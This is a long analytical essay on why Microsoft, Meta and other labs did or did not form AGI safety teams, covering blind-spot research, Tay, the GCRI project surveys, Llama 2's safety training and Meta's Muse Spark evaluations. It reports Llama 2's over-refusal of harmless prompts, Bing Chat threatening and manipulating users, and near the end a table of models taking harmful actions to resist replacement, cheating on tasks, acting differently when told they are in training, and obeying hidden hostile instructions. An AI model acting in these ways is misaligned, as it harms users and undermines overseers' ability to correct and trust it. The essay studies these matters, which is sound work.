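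Dietterich and Horvitz's main technical argument was that an intelligence explosion ran counter to what researchers knew about computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires. For many problems in learning and reasoning, the amount required grows so fast with the size of the problem that even a brilliant designer could not find a method that was always quick. They thought a machine that kept redesigning itself should therefore run into limits. They admitted that nobody had done formal work on this, and that such a machine might still make large jumps in ability.

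This is a reasonable argument against unlimited growth, but a weak one against machines that are smarter than people. The human brain is subject to the same limits, and complexity theory doesn't show that the brain is close to them. A machine could outwit its operators without solving every hard problem quickly.

They also pointed out that a system would not need much intelligence to be dangerous if people gave it unsupervised control of weapons or financial markets. They urged their colleagues to concentrate on nearer risks, which they divided into five classes: programming errors, cyberattacks, instructions that a system takes too literally, confusion when control passes between a machine and a person, and effects on jobs and wealth.

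The risk that a system will follow instructions too literally is closest to the concerns of DeepMind and OpenAI. If a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, it should not drive at 125 miles an hour. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that many stories about uncontrollable superintelligence were versions of this problem. They wanted systems that work out what people intend and "know when to stop and 'ask for directions'". To deal with surprises, they suggested adding a second process to monitor the system, check its actions against the designer's intentions, and step in or raise an alarm.

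Linn's *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns* presented the article on Microsoft Research's website, including its call for work on loss of control. In June 2016, less than a week after Google announced *Concrete Problems*, Horvitz gave a talk, *Reflections on Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, at a Carnegie Mellon University workshop on safety and control. The following year he ended an editorial in Science, *AI, people, and society*, with Isaac Asimov's advice to learn to handle danger safely rather than refuse to look at it.

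His optimism was partly circular, though. He expected people to stay in control because they would be proactive, which includes doing safety research. If most lab heads had shared his confidence and left that research to others, he would have lost one of his best reasons for being confident.

### Finding a model's blind spots

Horvitz did some of this research himself. In his 1990 doctoral thesis, he had studied how a machine with limited time could take account of its own limits when deciding how best to solve a problem. In the 2010s, he and Ece Kamar, another Microsoft researcher, studied mistakes that a system makes without detecting them.

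They and their co-authors called these mistakes "unknown unknowns", meaning wrong answers that a model gives confidently, so the user lacks the warning that an unsure model would provide. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a classifier trained only on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. The classifier may learn to go by color, since color separates the two groups perfectly, and then confidently call a white dog a cat.

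Suppose a model has confidently labeled thousands of pictures as cats, and the company using it can pay someone to check only a fifth of them. The model's confidence doesn't help much in choosing which ones to check. Lakkaraju, a Stanford student interning at Microsoft, and her colleagues started by sorting such pictures into groups with similar features and confidence scores, because if the model was wrong about one picture, it was probably wrong about others like it.

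Their program then chose which group to check next, much as a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. Each check of a picture $x$ has the value

$$u(x) = \mathbb{1}[\text{the model was wrong}] - \gamma \cdot \text{cost}(x)$$

where the first term is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. In the picture experiment $\gamma$ was 0.2 and every check had a cost of 1, so finding a mistake was worth 0.8 and finding none lost 0.2. After checking one picture from each group, the program always picked the group $i$ with the highest

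$$\bar u_t(i) + b_t(i)$$

Here $\bar u_t(i)$ is the average value of the checks made so far in that group, and $b_t(i)$ is a bonus that is larger when the program has made few checks there. The program therefore kept returning to groups where it had found mistakes but occasionally tried neglected ones. Unlike a slot machine, a group of pictures runs out, so the program gave older checks less weight. A check made when 80 pictures were left in a group counted for 60/80, or 0.75, once 60 were left.

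The researchers tested this on 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs, after removing every black cat and every dog that was not black from the half used for training. The program repeatedly checked a group of white chihuahuas and a group of brown dogs. It mostly skipped white cats, because the training data included them and the model rarely misclassified them. It did better than checking pictures at random, checking those with the lowest model confidence, or checking those least like the training data, even though the last method needs access to the training data and theirs does not.

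The sorting step also worked on four sets of pictures and text. It concentrated the mistakes in a few groups, with an entropy (a measure of how evenly they were spread) 32% to 37% lower than chance would have produced. The rule for choosing among groups did best on three of the four sets. An existing rule did slightly better on Amazon reviews, where a model trained on reviews of electronics was tested on reviews of books.

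The method depends on mistakes coming in clusters that the available features can describe. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledged this, saying that otherwise no program would do better than blind search. In three of the four tests, they created the clusters themselves by removing particular kinds of examples from the training data.

### Systems that know when to ask

Two years later, Kamar and Horvitz extended the idea to systems that act. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car that learns to drive in a simulator without ambulances. On a real road, the car can't tell an ambulance from other traffic, so it drives on when it should pull over, and more practice in the simulator would not help.

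They called a situation $s_{sim}$, as the system sees it, a blind spot if

$$\exists\, s_{real} \ \text{ such that } \ A\big(s_{real}, \pi_{sim}(s_{sim})\big) = 1$$

where $s_{real}$ is a real situation that looks to the system like $s_{sim}$, $\pi_{sim}(s_{sim})$ is the action it learned in the simulator, and $A$ is 1 if that action is unacceptable. One bad report is enough to prove that a situation is a blind spot. A thousand good reports cannot prove that it is safe, because there may have been no ambulance on any of those occasions.

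The researchers used feedback from an expert to train a classifier to estimate which situations were blind spots, so that the system could ask for help in those. One test used an altered version of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between pipes. In the simulator, the bird learned to fly high. In the "real" version, some pipes were copper, which the bird could not detect, and flying high near them could lose it 100 points. The results below are for a lenient expert, who objected only to the more serious mistakes.

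| How the bird learned when to ask | Score | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|
| It never asked | -316 | 0% |
| Watching the expert play | -186 | 23% |
| Watching the expert, who then reviewed the differences in their play | -373 | 5% |
| Playing while the expert corrected it | -125 | 14% |
| It always asked | 13 | 100% |

Surprisingly, adding a review made the bird do worse than if it had never asked for help. The expert flew low from the start around copper pipes. In the review, the expert judged the bird's different early moves harmless, so the bird didn't ask for help there and ended up flying high. Corrections worked better because they covered mistakes the bird was about to make, but a bird given corrections still scored far below one that always asked. The expert was also a program, which never got tired or distracted.

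This research is the closest Microsoft came to AGI safety in these years. It addresses the same problem as the fifth item in *Concrete Problems*, how to make a system behave well in conditions unlike those it was trained in, and its keywords include safety. The method, however, needs an overseer who can see what the system misses. A person can easily notice an ambulance, but if a machine understood more than its overseers did, they might miss the same danger or fail to recognize a bad action. The research did not address that case.

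This work continued for years. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) describes a method for inferring what an agent cannot see from the way it behaves, and a test on a simulated agent that could not tell red from green. When 30% of the agent's actions were random, a simpler version of the method wrongly attributed the random actions to additional blind spots.

Later tests also showed how hard blind spots were to find. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) compared four methods on photographs, using models with deliberately planted blind spots. The best method found 48% of them on average, while Barlow, which Kamar, Horvitz and others had developed, found 9%.

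### Tay

Microsoft's best-known AI failure of the decade was Tay, an experimental chatbot that its research arm and its Bing search unit released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users soon got it to post racist and otherwise offensive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within 16 hours. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologized two days later, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Lee said in his post, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked the one that users found.

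Microsoft staff have since described Tay as a turning point. Fortune (2023) quoted one executive saying that the lesson was to "get really serious" about safety and ethics rather than give up on such projects. Sarah Bird, who led responsible-AI work there, called it a very important learning experience, and Calcalist's *Microsoft's Sarah Bird* reported that Microsoft had set up her department as a result. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, discussed the subject at the London launch of his 2017 book. ITPro's *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO* reported his answer to people who feared that AI would get out of hand, which was that the designers were responsible for controlling it and needed principles for doing so. Microsoft later published guidelines for building chatbots and added a module on responsible design to its free online courses.

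On these accounts, Tay is a good example of the demand explanation. Customers would not want a chatbot that insulted them, so Microsoft paid people to prevent that. Tay was an experiment and earned nothing, but it embarrassed Microsoft, which hoped to sell similar systems.

The accounts probably oversimplify Tay's influence, since most come from people who worked at Microsoft and wanted to show that it had learned from Tay. Horvitz, a senior figure at the company, had already been asking for more work on reliability and misuse since 2009. Tay may have led other executives to listen to him.

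### Aether, the Office of Responsible AI and FATE

In 2016, Horvitz and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, founded a committee called Aether, which stands for "AI and ethics in engineering and research". *Aether Committee*, a history on Horvitz's website, describes the committee's founding without mentioning Tay. The committee brought together researchers, engineers, lawyers and policy staff from across the company to advise Microsoft's leaders. Its working groups covered subjects such as fairness, explanation, and reliability and safety.

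Aether's Sensitive Uses group had the most direct power. In 2017 it proposed a special review for any product with a significant chance that using or misusing it would seriously injure someone, damage a person's legal position or opportunities in life, or restrict human rights. These reviews led Microsoft to limit some deals with customers and turn others down.

In 2019 Aether helped create the Office of Responsible AI, which took over the reviews. In ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*, Natasha Crampton, who ran the office, called it "the governance complement to the advisory function" of Aether. Her staff wrote the rules that product teams had to follow.

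Aether also assembled groups to study new technology for weeks or months. One group examined an early version of GitHub Copilot, which writes computer code, and another examined GPT-4, which Microsoft later put into Bing Chat. Months before general release, the groups studied what the systems could do and how they might misbehave. This was the closest Aether came to the work of an AGI safety team, but the groups were temporary and their immediate job was to advise product teams.

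Microsoft Research did have a lasting team of full-time researchers on the social effects of AI, the New York-based FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics). Timnit Gebru worked there before she joined Google. While at Microsoft, she and Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a study of commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Microsoft's system misclassified roughly one in five darker-skinned women and almost no lighter-skinned men. The research was important and criticized the company that paid for some of it, but it was about systems already on sale.

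Horvitz also helped start the Partnership on AI in 2016 to bring companies and outside groups together on good practice. In a statement on its website, he named safety as one of its subjects, along with ethics, privacy, transparency, bias and inclusiveness. Its board included Greg Corrado of Google, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela of Facebook and Thore Graepel of DeepMind. OpenAI joined in 2017. Since all five companies took part, membership cannot explain why only some had safety teams.

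### Whether Microsoft had an AGI safety team

None of these groups meets the definition. Aether's members mostly had other jobs, the Office of Responsible AI made and enforced rules, and FATE studied harms of current systems. Kamar and Horvitz's continuing research was clearly useful for safety, but they tested their methods on ordinary classifiers and simple games and presented the work as a way to make deployed systems more reliable. Microsoft Research employed around a thousand people, so a small group could have gone unnoticed. Still, Horvitz spoke about long-term risk so often that he would probably have mentioned a team working on it. Microsoft did not announce a team devoted to superintelligence until 2025.

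It is harder to say whether Microsoft's leaders held a risk belief. Horvitz thought AGI risk needed work now but did not think it was serious, and the definition requires both. On a strict reading, Microsoft had neither the belief nor the team, which fits the belief explanation. If the definition is read more loosely, Microsoft's leaders were concerned about the risk, but their concern did not produce a team.

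Gates is a more awkward case, because he was a founder and said plainly that he was concerned. But by 2015 he had not been chief executive for fifteen years and had given up the chairmanship, though he remained on the board and advised Nadella. Microsoft had also been running research labs for more than two decades. A founder who becomes worried that late has much less influence on hiring than Legg had at a company he was still building. Gates's case shows at most that a founder's concern is not enough by itself.

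Microsoft's concern about long-term risk mostly produced panels and committees, and Horvitz's beliefs offer one explanation. Someone who thinks a danger is small and distant, but not impossible, has good reason to keep watching it, and a study that reports every five years is a cheap way to do so. A research team costs much more, and its leader has to find useful work for it now. FATE gives some support to this explanation, because Microsoft paid full-time researchers to study harms that were already happening. But FATE's subject also mattered to customers, so demand could explain its existence just as well.

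Horvitz may simply have preferred to work through committees. He was a former president of his field's main society and was good at bringing eminent people together. DeepMind's founders thought the problem was urgent, and they also asked Google for an ethics board before they hired any safety researchers. Horvitz thought some of the technical work was worth doing immediately, so he and Kamar did it. He could have assigned a few researchers the two safety topics in his 2014 memo and told them to assume that the machines would be much more capable, but there is no public record that he tried.

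## Surveys of safety work across many AGI projects

With only five labs to compare, coincidence could explain a good deal. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, tried to list every project in the world working toward AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) lists 45. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) lists 72, based on a wider search. Both surveys rate how far each project engaged with AGI safety. They cover many more cases than the five-lab comparison, but in much less depth.

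### How the surveys worked

The surveys used only public information. For the first, according to GCRI, Baum searched 11 technical surveys, eight years of an AGI journal, seven years of conference proceedings, two online lists and the web. The 2020 team added Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 25 of the second survey's 39 new projects there. Most of the growth in the list came from better searching, since at least 70 projects already existed in 2017.

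To get onto the 2020 list, a project had to be working toward AGI and show some activity between 2018 and 2020. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out labs that did only deep learning unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many such labs to examine one by one. They gave each project on the list one of four safety ratings:

- *Active*: it has dedicated efforts to address AGI safety.
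- *Moderate*: it acknowledges the issue but has no dedicated efforts.
- *Dismissive*: it argues that concerns about AGI safety are wrong or misguided.
- *Unspecified*: public sources don't reveal enough to decide.

When a project fitted more than one description, Fitzgerald and colleagues gave it the most favorable of the matching ratings. For example, they rated Susaro, a small company, as active. Its website promised unprecedented safety, but its leader wrote that a whole class of AGI doomsday scenarios was "logically incoherent".

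### How many projects worked on safety

Fitzgerald and colleagues could identify a position on safety for 34 of the 72 projects. They rated 18 as active on safety, 12 as moderate and 4 as dismissive. The other 38 had said nothing clear enough to rate. By the same method, 16 of the 70 projects known to have existed in 2017 were active on safety, so the share barely changed, from 23% to 25%.

These figures help test one of the rival explanations, that a lab will study how to control AGI simply because it intends to build it. In principle all 72 projects intended to build it, but only a quarter had a visible safety effort. Many were too small for this to mean much. Thirty had about five full-time staff or fewer, and some were one person's hobby. Of the 19 projects with roughly 15 or more full-time staff, seven (37%) were active on safety. Projects of this size could have spared someone for safety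 work, but most had none on the public record.

Even this comparison includes odd cases, since two of the four largest projects, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were academic efforts to simulate brains. The survey counts brain simulation as a type of AGI, but Blue Brain was simulating a mouse's brain, and its staff had little reason to worry about losing control of it. The result agrees with the evidence from FAIR that ambition alone doesn't produce safety work, but it adds less than one would expect from a survey of 72 projects.

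### Companies, universities and stated goals

Baum concluded in 2017 that corporate projects were more likely than academic ones to be active on safety. He also found that companies tended to say they wanted to benefit humanity, while academics wanted to advance knowledge. The 2020 report describes similar clusters. Its totals combine active and moderate projects, but readers can use its individual entries to count only the active ones.

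| Projects | Number | Active | Active or moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based only in companies | 42 | 9 (21%) | 19 (45%) |
| Based only in universities | 13 | 4 (31%) | 5 (38%) |
| Based only in nonprofits | 4 | 3 (75%) | 3 (75%) |
| Goal: only to benefit humanity | 20 | 7 (35%) | 11 (55%) |
| Goal: only to advance knowledge | 11 | 3 (27%) | 4 (36%) |
| No goal identified | 18 | 2 (11%) | 7 (39%) |

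The difference between companies and universities is slight. One more engaged academic project would have erased it, and universities are ahead if only active projects are counted. Baum's earlier finding probably depended on which companies he had identified. Of the 39 projects added in 2020, 29 were private companies, mostly small ones, and few of them were active on safety.

The link with stated goals is a little stronger, but it would have disappeared if two more of the 11 projects that wanted only to advance knowledge had been engaged with safety. The survey's method also makes some link likely. A company that publishes a page about AGI and the future of humanity will probably mention both benefits and dangers, so the same page leads to its goal being classed as humanitarian and to a better safety rating, while a professor who describes a model of human memory may mention neither.

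The projects' stated goals do not help test whether companies did safety research to sell products. Only three projects listed profit as a goal, although 45 were at least partly based in companies. Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded only explicit statements and warned that the real number of projects with profit as a goal was probably higher.

### What the surveys found at the large labs

The table gives the 2020 ratings for the labs compared here and for five others. The last column lists what their leaders had said about AGI risk, where known.

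| Project | Rating | Evidence for the rating | Leaders' view of AGI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Active | Research with OpenAI on long-term safety | Legg thought it serious |
| OpenAI | Active | Safe AGI is part of its mission; research with DeepMind | Altman and Musk thought it serious |
| CommAI (FAIR) | Moderate | Facebook's membership of the Partnership on AI | LeCun dismissed it |
| Microsoft Research AI | Unspecified | Safety work on aircraft only | Horvitz thought it small and distant but worth studying |
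| Baidu Research | Unspecified | Nothing about AGI | Ng, its former chief scientist, thought fears overblown |
| Tencent AI Lab | Unspecified | None found | Not recorded |
| Uber AI Labs | Unspecified | None found | Not recorded |
| Vicarious | Active | Promises about industrial and product safety | Not recorded |
| GoodAI | Active | A dedicated safety team | Not recorded |

Google Brain, the hardest of the five cases, has no rating in the surveys. Fitzgerald and colleagues noted that its researchers had worked with DeepMind on AGI, but judged Brain to be mainly a machine-learning group and put it in an appendix of other notable projects.

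The decision to leave Brain out also looks inconsistent. The survey included Tencent, whose website did not mention AGI as a research interest, because the company had reported that a program that beat top players at a video game would help it advance toward AGI. It included Baidu because the company had claimed to be working on AGI in 2018, although AGI no longer seemed to be a major theme there by 2020.

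Six projects on the list belonged to publicly traded companies: DeepMind, CommAI, Microsoft Research AI, Baidu Research, Tencent AI Lab and Uber AI Labs. DeepMind was the only one rated active, and the only one known to have had a founder who feared AGI. Baidu, Tencent and Uber all depended on AI and could expect to depend on it more. If that expectation were enough to produce an AGI safety team, at least one of the three would probably have had one.

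However, the evidence from these three companies is thin. The survey team searched mainly in English, so it could easily have missed safety work at the two Chinese companies. Uber closed its lab in 2020, after only about four years.

Baidu is the most informative of the three because Andrew Ng stated his opinion publicly. He said Baidu took safety and ethics seriously but that fears about killer robots were overblown. His comments were not specifically about AGI, so Fitzgerald and colleagues did not rate Baidu as dismissive. Baidu had a skeptical chief scientist and no visible safety team, which fits the belief explanation.

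GoodAI may be the best candidate for a sixth case. This Czech company, led by the computer game entrepreneur Marek Rosa, reported having a dedicated AI safety team under Marek Havrda. No other entry among the 72, including DeepMind's and OpenAI's, identifies both a safety team and its leader. Rosa said he had wanted to create general AI since he was 15, and his company aimed to develop it safely and "as fast as possible". Its entry doesn't include whether he thought AGI could cause a catastrophe, or when he hired Havrda. GoodAI supports the belief explanation if Rosa was worried before the team existed, and is a counterexample if he wasn't.

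### Ratings based on slogans and memberships

Some of the active ratings rest on very little evidence. Cognitive Science & Solutions, a small American company, received one for describing its AI as trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable. Cyc, a decades-old project to give computers common sense, received one because a partner company's website said its software could justify its conclusions. Neither claim shows that anyone was working on controlling AGI, though an explanation may help a user catch a mistake.

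Vicarious, a robotics company in San Francisco, is a similar case. On its website, the company promised "high standards of industrial safety" and said it would address many safety issues as it developed its products. But any robot maker has to keep its machines from injuring people, whatever its founders think about AGI.

Other projects with at least as much evidence of attention to safety got lower ratings. Mauhn, a Belgian company whose motto promised a focus on ethics and safety, was rated only moderate, as was Brain Simulator II, whose creator had written a book with a chapter on threats from AGI. A claim about explainable AI does not seem to be stronger evidence than either of these.

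CommAI's moderate rating depends entirely on Facebook co-founding the Partnership on AI, which expressed concern about AI safety. Fitzgerald and colleagues wrote that CommAI itself showed no direct involvement. They also cited Facebook's membership in the Partnership when they classified CommAI's goal as humanitarian, so one corporate decision affected two of the survey's attributes.

Microsoft had also helped found the Partnership, and the survey cited this as evidence for its moderate rating of Maluuba, an AI company Microsoft had bought. But Microsoft Research AI, which had the same parent, got no credit for it. The omission is stranger because Eric Horvitz, who led Microsoft Research AI, had been publicly calling for research on loss of control for about a decade. By the survey's own definitions, he had at least acknowledged the issue. An unspecified rating can therefore simply mean that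 the survey team missed something.

The team described their method as interpretive, published the reasons for each rating and acknowledged that other researchers might classify the same projects differently. They also corrected earlier mistakes. In 2017 Baum had overlooked a paper with some early ideas for making brain-like AGI safer. After finding it, they reclassified Leabra, an academic project, from unspecified to active. Because the sample had only 13 purely academic projects, this one change raised their active share from 23% to 31%.

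### Why the ratings can't test the effect of beliefs

The rating scale combines what people think about AGI risk with what they do about it, which makes it hard to tell whether founders' beliefs led to safety teams. This is a deeper problem than the inconsistencies, which a more careful team could fix.

Jeffrey Hawkins, who led a brain-inspired project called HTM, wrote that he did not see machine intelligence "posing any threat to humanity". Fitzgerald and colleagues rated HTM dismissive because of this opinion. Peter Voss, who led a project called AGi3, said in an interview that AGI involved risks, and they rated his project moderate. Neither rating depended on whether the project employed anyone to work on safety.

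A researcher who sorted the 72 projects by their leaders' opinions might find that projects with worried leaders had better safety ratings. Some of that pattern would appear even if the leaders' opinions had no effect on hiring, because those opinions helped determine the ratings. For example, a founder could move a project's rating from unspecified to moderate by expressing worry in a single interview.

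The surveys also apply this standard unevenly. LeCun had publicly dismissed the danger as firmly as Hawkins had, but CommAI's entry doesn't mention him and names two of the project's researchers, Marco Baroni and Tomas Mikolov, as the main leaders of FAIR. Including LeCun's opinion would not have changed the rating, since a project that both acknowledged and dismissed the issue still counted as moderate.

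The surveys also lack the dates needed to show whether worry about catastrophe came before or after a safety team was formed. They record what a project had said or done by 2017 or 2020, and often cite an undated web page. A company that hired safety researchers for commercial reasons, and whose founder only later began to talk about catastrophe, would look the same in this data as a company whose founder was worried from the start.

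To test the belief explanation, someone would have to record the founder's opinion and the safety team separately, with a date for each. They would also need the number of staff, since a project with three people can't reasonably be expected to assign one of them to safety. The entries for DeepMind and OpenAI already cite some relevant evidence, namely the two labs' joint research. For most of the smaller projects, the necessary documents may never have existed.

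### Counting safety papers

Counting papers would at least measure work instead of opinions. A forum author known as Larks reviewed safety research every year from 2016 to 2021, and Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel published a bibliographic database of the field in 2020. Neither source is a neutral census of company labs. Larks wrote mainly for people deciding which safety organizations to support. One reader recommended *2016 ai risk literature review and charity comparison* as an overview of papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Both groups relied on donations, unlike Google, Facebook and Microsoft, so a reviewer writing for donors had less reason to search the companies' labs thoroughly.

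The result also depends on what counts as a safety paper, and the choice of definition could easily change the order in which the labs rank. A broad definition would include Google Brain's robustness and interpretability research and Microsoft's work on blind spots, and a still broader one would add FAIR's papers on offensive chatbots. A definition limited to AGI would leave Brain with little beyond *Concrete Problems*.

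Joint papers also complicate these surveys. A reviewer can credit a paper like *Concrete Problems* to every institution involved or only to the one that led the work, and the choice makes a large difference for a lab with few safety papers.

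## Safety work at Google, Meta and Microsoft after they released chatbots

Microsoft, Google and Meta all released chatbots in 2023, which allows a second test. A company that sells a chatbot needs it to behave well. If demand drives safety research, then its leaders' opinions of AGI should stop mattering once it starts selling one. The belief explanation predicts that such a company will still have no AGI safety team until someone who fears AGI gets power over hiring.

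The result depends on what one counts as safety research. Some of it improves how a product behaves, for instance by training a chatbot not to insult people or explain how to build a bomb. Other researchers study whether more capable future models might deceive their developers or hide their abilities during a test. Customers quickly notice when a chatbot is rude, but they can't tell whether a model behaves well only when it detects a test.

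### How Meta trained Llama 2

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models that people could download for free, including versions trained for conversation. The developers worked in a product group called GenAI, not at FAIR. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) gave a commercial reason for the conversational training. They wrote that heavy training on human preferences had made ChatGPT and its rivals more usable as well as safer, and that no freely available model was a good substitute for them.

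The team started with 27,540 example answers from paid annotators. They compared 180 of these with answers from the partly trained model and found that the model's answers were often as good. So they put more of their effort into RLHF and collected 1,418,091 human comparisons, over eight times as many as Anthropic's two public datasets contained.

They trained one reward model to score helpfulness and another to score safety, because instructions for making a bomb could be helpful and unsafe at once. Annotators also recorded how much better the preferred answer was. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the reward model's loss was

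$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the score and $m$ is a margin. With $m=0$, this is the loss from the 2017 experiment on human preferences for a case where the person has a clear favorite. If the scores are 3 and 1, a margin of 1 raises the loss from about 0.13 to 0.31, so the reward model has to separate the two answers further. The team used larger margins for bigger differences in quality. The safety model picked the answer people preferred 94% of the time when they thought it significantly better, but only 55% when they saw almost no difference.

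Many members of the team had expected to rely on example answers and thought of reinforcement learning as "a somewhat shadowy field". They changed their minds because reinforcement learning worked well and saved time and money. This is some evidence against Paul Christiano's view that training on good examples would have done nearly as well, though it was one team's experience and not a controlled comparison.

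Little of the method Meta used to make Llama 2 safer was new. The basic loss function followed OpenAI's InstructGPT, and some of the safety comparisons came from Anthropic. Touvron and colleagues also used context distillation, which Anthropic researchers had described in 2021. Meta's researchers put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a hostile prompt, collected the model's safer answers, and trained the model to give those answers without the instruction. Meta adopted these techniques because it needed a usable chatbot, but labs whose founders feared AGI had developed them first.

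To measure the effect of safety training, the researchers trained six versions of the model on about 900,000 examples of helpfulness and varying shares of about 100,000 safety examples, from none to all. More safety data raised the average safety score without lowering the helpfulness score, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Such refusals were rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but much more common on 210 prompts that only sounded dangerous, such as one for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". A critical review, *Llama We Doing This Again?*, called the 0.05% figure clearly false. The figure may be right for the prompts the team used, but it is weak evidence of how often users would see such refusals.

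More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights, tried to provoke harmful output so that developers could correct it, a practice called red-teaming. On the smallest model, the number of successful attacks per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. Meta held back a 34-billion-parameter version because there had not been time to red-team it properly.

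Meta made this large safety effort even though its leaders dismissed AGI risk. That fits the demand explanation well, but the work dealt almost entirely with harmful requests: help with crimes, hateful content, or medical and financial advice from an unqualified source. Meta also released the underlying models without the safety training and recommended that developers add their own safeguards. A company mainly worried about what its models might do would have been less likely to release them that way.

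### How Microsoft dealt with Bing Chat

Microsoft opened Bing Chat to testers on 7 February 2023. The chatbot ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Within days, people were posting conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it sometimes copied the user's tone. On 17 February it limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day, and it relaxed the limits over the following months. The limits greatly reduced the embarrassment, and nobody had to work out why the model had declared its love for a journalist. Companies can often meet demand for a well-behaved product with simple restrictions like these, so that demand doesn't reliably lead to research.

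In March 2023, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's principles to products. The team had about 30 members in 2020 and seven after a reorganization in late 2022. A manager had told the team that senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, and by the company's count, the number of people working on responsible AI across Microsoft rose from about 350 to more than 400 during 2023, though many of them also had other jobs.

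Meta broke up its Responsible AI team that November and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products. Both companies still wanted people who could control how a chatbot behaved, but wanted them to work closely with product teams. Neither reorganization created a group to study future systems.

### Where Meta's alignment staff came from

Meta put its chatbot, Meta AI, into its apps in September 2023. For well over a year afterward, there was little public evidence that anyone at the company was working full-time on controlling more capable models. Any effect the release had on staffing for this work therefore seems to have been slow.

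Outside pressure led Meta to publish a plan for handling severe risks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta, Google, Microsoft and other companies had promised to publish such plans before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) dates Meta's plan to 3 February, a week before the Paris meeting. The plan dealt with catastrophic outcomes from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons. It covered human misuse of a model but not the risk of a model acting against its developers' wishes.

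In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 to a poor reception. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* that this failure drove Zuckerberg to rebuild the company's whole AI organization. That summer Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which supplied training data and tests to AI developers, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new organization called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Kan and colleagues write that the deal also brought Meta the best people from Scale's Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab. Summer Yue, who had led that lab, became a director of alignment under Wang.

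Wang had already taken a public position on AGI risk in March 2025, when he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The paper treats loss of control as one of the main dangers of advanced AI, along with terrorism and conflict between states. Wang had therefore stated a belief about risk before the lab he headed had an alignment team, as the belief explanation predicts. However, Scale sold evaluations to AI companies, so its safety lab had a commercial purpose before Meta hired anyone from it.

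LeCun's departure came too late to explain the change. He announced in November 2025, months after Yue and her colleagues had arrived, that he was leaving to start his own company. He had not run Meta's AI research day to day since 2018. In August 2025, Meta split its new labs into four teams, one of which was FAIR, directed by Rob Fergus. None of the four was a safety team, so the alignment staff worked inside a larger organization whose main purpose was to build more capable models.

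Outside pressure probably affected the second version of Meta's plan, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which made loss of control one of three areas of catastrophic risk. Meta described the part on loss of control as new. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish such frameworks, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. Meta would therefore have had to address loss of control whoever was in charge, though the law did not require the hires it had already made in 2025.

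The new leadership therefore best explains why Meta gained alignment staff. Product demand contributed indirectly, since Zuckerberg would have had less reason to replace the old leadership if Llama 4 had done well. He seems to have wanted a better model, and he acquired an alignment group along with the people he hired to build that model.

### What Meta tested in its Muse models

Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from the new labs, in April 2026. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* lists Meta's "Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" as an author. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk were the main people deciding whether the model's risks were acceptable. The team also tested whether the model would hide its abilities, evade monitoring or resist replacement, whereas Llama 2's red-teamers had mostly looked for harmful answers.

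The report compares Muse Spark with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Lower figures are better in the table below, except in the training row, where the best score is zero.

| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions in staged conflicts over the model's goals or replacement | 47.7% | 0% | 0% | 51.4% |
| Cheating on impossible programming tasks | 0% | 0% | 2.9% | 11.8% |
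| Difference in behavior when told it is in training | 1.8 | 0.4 | -2.8 | 37.0 |
| Obeying hostile instructions hidden in material it reads | 11.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% |

Meta judged the risk of losing control of Muse Spark to be moderate or lower, mainly because the model lacked the necessary abilities. For instance, it struggled to pursue a hidden objective while also doing its assigned task. The risk from chemical and biological weapons was more serious. Meta could not rule out that, without safeguards, the model would substantially help someone make such a weapon, so it added safeguards before release.

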